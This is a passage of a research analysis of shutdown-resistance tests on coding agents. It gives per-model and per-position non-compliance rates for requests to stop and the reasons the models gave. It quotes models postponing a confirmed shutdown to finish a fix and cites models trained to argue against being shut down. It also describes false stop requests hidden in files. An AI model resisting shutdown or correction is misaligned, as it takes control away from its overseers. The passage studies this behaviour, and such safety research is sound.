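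Overall non-compliance was low, at 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench it rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the trajectory to 1.2% in the last, or from about 7 responses to about 25, each out of slightly more than 2,000. It had already reached 1.2% before the halfway point. On Terminal-Bench it started at 4.0%, peaked at 4.5% just after the middle, and fell to 1.9% at the end. On SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%.

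These averages combine models that moved in opposite directions. The next table compares the percentage of non-compliant responses near the start and near the end of the trajectory. Its last two columns come from smaller runs in which the models could not check the signature.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
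| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 → 6.1 | 1.0 → 8.7 | 1.1 → 3.0 | 6.5 → 20.0 | 3.2 → 20.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.4 → 1.1 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 0.0 → 16.7 | 19.4 → 30.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.3 → 0.7 | 21.6 → 2.9 | 6.3 → 4.4 | 9.7 → 6.7 | 35.5 → 60.0 |
| All seven models | 0.3 → 1.2 | 4.0 → 1.9 | 1.2 → 1.5 | 2.3 → 10.0 | 14.8 → 22.9 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ended higher than it started in every column, and it accounts for nearly three quarters of the overall rise on SWE-bench. It is the best candidate for a model whose resistance grows with progress. But its rise was uneven, and we picked it out of seven models after seeing the results, which makes a striking pattern less surprising. The columns without a signature check are also based on very few responses. Without the check, DeepSeek's increase on Terminal-Bench is from one response out of 31 to six out of 30.

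The trend can depend heavily on the setup. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell steeply when it could check the signature and rose when it couldn't. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The runs without a check counted every response that didn't stop as non-compliant, whereas the main tests put responses that neither stopped nor continued the task in a separate category. On Terminal-Bench, 6.0% of all responses fell into that category, more than were scored as non-compliant. If such responses were more common at some positions than at others, counting them as non-compliant could change the shape of the curve.

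### The reasons models gave

Some models cited their progress. In one test, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled-shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". An agent that considered only future results could raise the same objection, however long the fix had taken.

Biyani and colleagues used Jev, the decision model from the investment tests, to assign each non-compliant response one main reason. Being nearly finished was the reason in 14.4% of these responses on SWE-bench, 5.4% on Terminal-Bench and 8.0% on SWE-chat. This amounts to about 86 responses, or one in every 700 tests. Putting the task ahead of the request, without claiming to be nearly finished, was more common on Terminal-Bench (22.0%) and SWE-chat (25.8%), but less common on SWE-bench (12.0%). The next table gives some of the reasons as percentages of all responses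 at each position, including compliant ones.

| Position in the trajectory | All non-compliance | Request seems suspicious | Task comes first | Nearly finished | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, first tenth | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| SWE-bench, last tenth | 1.21 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench, first tenth | 3.97 | 2.84 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Terminal-Bench, just after the middle | 4.52 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
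| Terminal-Bench, last tenth | 1.87 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| SWE-chat, 10–26% | 1.20 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SWE-chat, 74–90% | 1.47 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

On SWE-bench, no model claimed to be nearly finished in the first 40% of the trajectory. Such claims became more common later, but they explain only about a quarter of the overall rise. Most of it came from models that carried on without giving a reason. These models may have been protecting their work or may have failed to act on the message. In web tasks, Zou and colleagues found that even capable agents often continue with outdated assumptions after a user changes the request.

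On Terminal-Bench, claims of being nearly finished peaked soon after the middle of the task and had almost disappeared by the end. This is odd if the claims reflect how close the model is to finishing. One possible explanation is that an agent on a command-line task leaves its results on the machine as it works, whereas a SWE-bench agent has to submit its repair at the end. An agent in the last tenth of a Terminal-Bench task might then lose little if interrupted. Biyani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

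A model's stated reason may also not be the cause of its behavior. Jev judged the models' explanations, not their motives, and assigned only one reason even when a response gave several. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to oppose shutdown by citing accumulated context and unfinished work. In one conversation, such a model played a help-desk assistant during a move to new user accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available and cited the troubleshooting context it had built up. Because it had learned to argue this way in training, the argument is poor evidence of how much it would have lost if shut down.

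### What else changes along the trajectory

A position of 80% in ShutdownMod means that 80% of the recorded messages came before the request, not that the agent had done 80% of the work. An agent might find the fault in the first few messages and spend the rest testing its repair, or spend most of the record on an approach that fails.

Even if messages measured work perfectly, the tests could not separate the effect of work spent from that of work remaining, because the two add up to a fixed total, as in the ten-hour task. The released trajectories might allow a partial check, since they vary in length. Researchers could take requests that arrived with ten messages left and compare those that came after twenty messages of work with those that came after sixty. But longer trajectories probably come from harder tasks, so this would not replace an experiment that varies spent work, remaining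 work and saved state independently.

On Terminal-Bench, models also called the request suspicious less often as the trajectory progressed, from 2.8% of all responses in the first tenth to 0.3% in the last. If we leave those responses out, non-compliance rises from 1.1% at the start to 3.5% just after the middle, then falls to 1.6% at the end. Excluding them makes the starting rate much lower but doesn't remove the late fall, so suspicion explains only part of the pattern.

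An agent is sometimes right to distrust a request to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid a false request to stop in the files or query results that an agent read during a task, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. Qwen's frequent refusals early in Terminal-Bench tasks may therefore come from the same distrust, rather than from attachment to a task it had barely begun.

A longer record can also make the situation look more real. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. For SWE-chat, the average estimate fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones. If the tested models also found the early requests more test-like, they might have resisted less at that stage, which would make resistance appear to grow with progress. The estimates for the two benchmarks hardly changed, so suspicion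 of a test can't easily explain the rise on SWE-bench.

The work in the record may not be the model's own. On the two benchmarks, each model received a record it had produced itself, but on SWE-chat all seven models received the same recorded sessions, regardless of which model had done the original work. Comparing the benchmarks with SWE-chat can't show whether models protect their own work more, because the tasks, interfaces and scoring rules also differed.

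### Why did cancellation meet the least resistance?

The six requests gave different reasons for stopping. The table shows how often models failed to comply with each, as a percentage of responses at all positions.

| Request | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the token budget is used up | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Production incident needs the resources | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
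| Human overseer orders an emergency halt | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Plain instruction to stop | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Requesting team has cancelled the task | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

Non-compliance was lowest for cancellation in all three collections. If an agent cared only about completing its task, its non-compliance would be highest for cancellation, since it has the most to lose from it.

The most likely explanation is that the cancellation also removed the reason to finish. The model was told that its changes would not be merged into the project, so finishing would no longer help the user. A scheduled shutdown leaves the original request in force, so the agent has conflicting instructions to stop and to repair the fault. The arithmetic experiments had the same conflict, and resistance disappeared when the researchers resolved it.

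The reasons models gave fit this explanation. Across the three collections, models put the task first or claimed to be nearly finished in about 167 responses to the scheduled shutdown and about six responses to the cancellation, out of roughly 10,400 tests of each request. On SWE-bench, the scheduled shutdown and the budget warning also had the largest rises from the first tenth of the trajectory to the last. The rate rose from 0.2% to 2.7% for the scheduled shutdown and from 0.6% to 2.5% for the budget warning, compared with 0.0% to 0.8% for the cancellation.

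A budget warning can encourage an agent to hurry. In one response, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The warning tells the agent to stop, but it also implies that the work still matters and that time is short.

Cancellation might simply have sounded more believable. Of the Terminal-Bench responses that did not comply with the production-incident request, 71% called it suspicious, compared with 29% for cancellation. Cancellation still has the lowest rate in every collection if we leave out responses that called the request suspicious, although the differences on SWE-bench and SWE-chat are small.

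The wording also varied in other ways, so Biyani and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive. In the runs without a signature check, agents failed to comply with the human overseer's order even less often than with cancellation, at 0.9% against 3.1% on SWE-bench and 3.1% against 5.1% on Terminal-Bench. An apparent human emergency can evidently affect compliance as much as the news that nobody needs the work. A cleaner test would keep the wording of the scheduled shutdown and add a sentence saying whether anyone still needs the result.

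### Other tests of interruption

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) compares requests not to start with requests to stop. Agents connected to a server and received either a notice forbidding automated access or, in a separate task, a request to stop after their first or second command. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials when the notice came before it started, but stopped in none of 20 trials when the request appeared in a command's output partway through. Munirathinam suggests that an agent that has begun is committed to finishing, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped more often partway through (80% of trials) than it withdrew before starting (55%).

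The agents had run at most two commands when the halt arrived, so they had little work to be committed to. The tasks and the wording of the notices also differed. Munirathinam combined the results for the two timings in the main halt experiment, but separating them would not reveal an effect of progress because neither OpenAI model stopped in any of the 40 trials.

The same experiment shows that an agent can easily miss a request. The two OpenAI models never acknowledged a halt that appeared in a command's output, but always acknowledged one that appeared as a message in the conversation. They carried on in both cases, so missing the halt can't be the whole explanation. ShutdownMod shows a similar difference between its collections. On SWE-bench, where the request replaced a command's output, 52% of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, compared with only 9% on SWE-chat, where the request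 was in a user's message.

Other recent work on interruption addresses different questions. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) measures how well models perform when time runs out or new information arrives while they are reasoning, not whether they are willing to stop. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the behavior. They found no study whose results they could confidently extend to real use.

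No published shutdown test seems to vary whether the agent's work is saved. ShutdownMod could do so with little change, because its requests don't mention what will happen to the files. Half of the scheduled-shutdown requests could add that the system has saved everything and the task will resume later, and the other half could say that the task will restart from the beginning. If models comply more often when their work is safe, and the difference grows later in the trajectory, they are protecting their progress.
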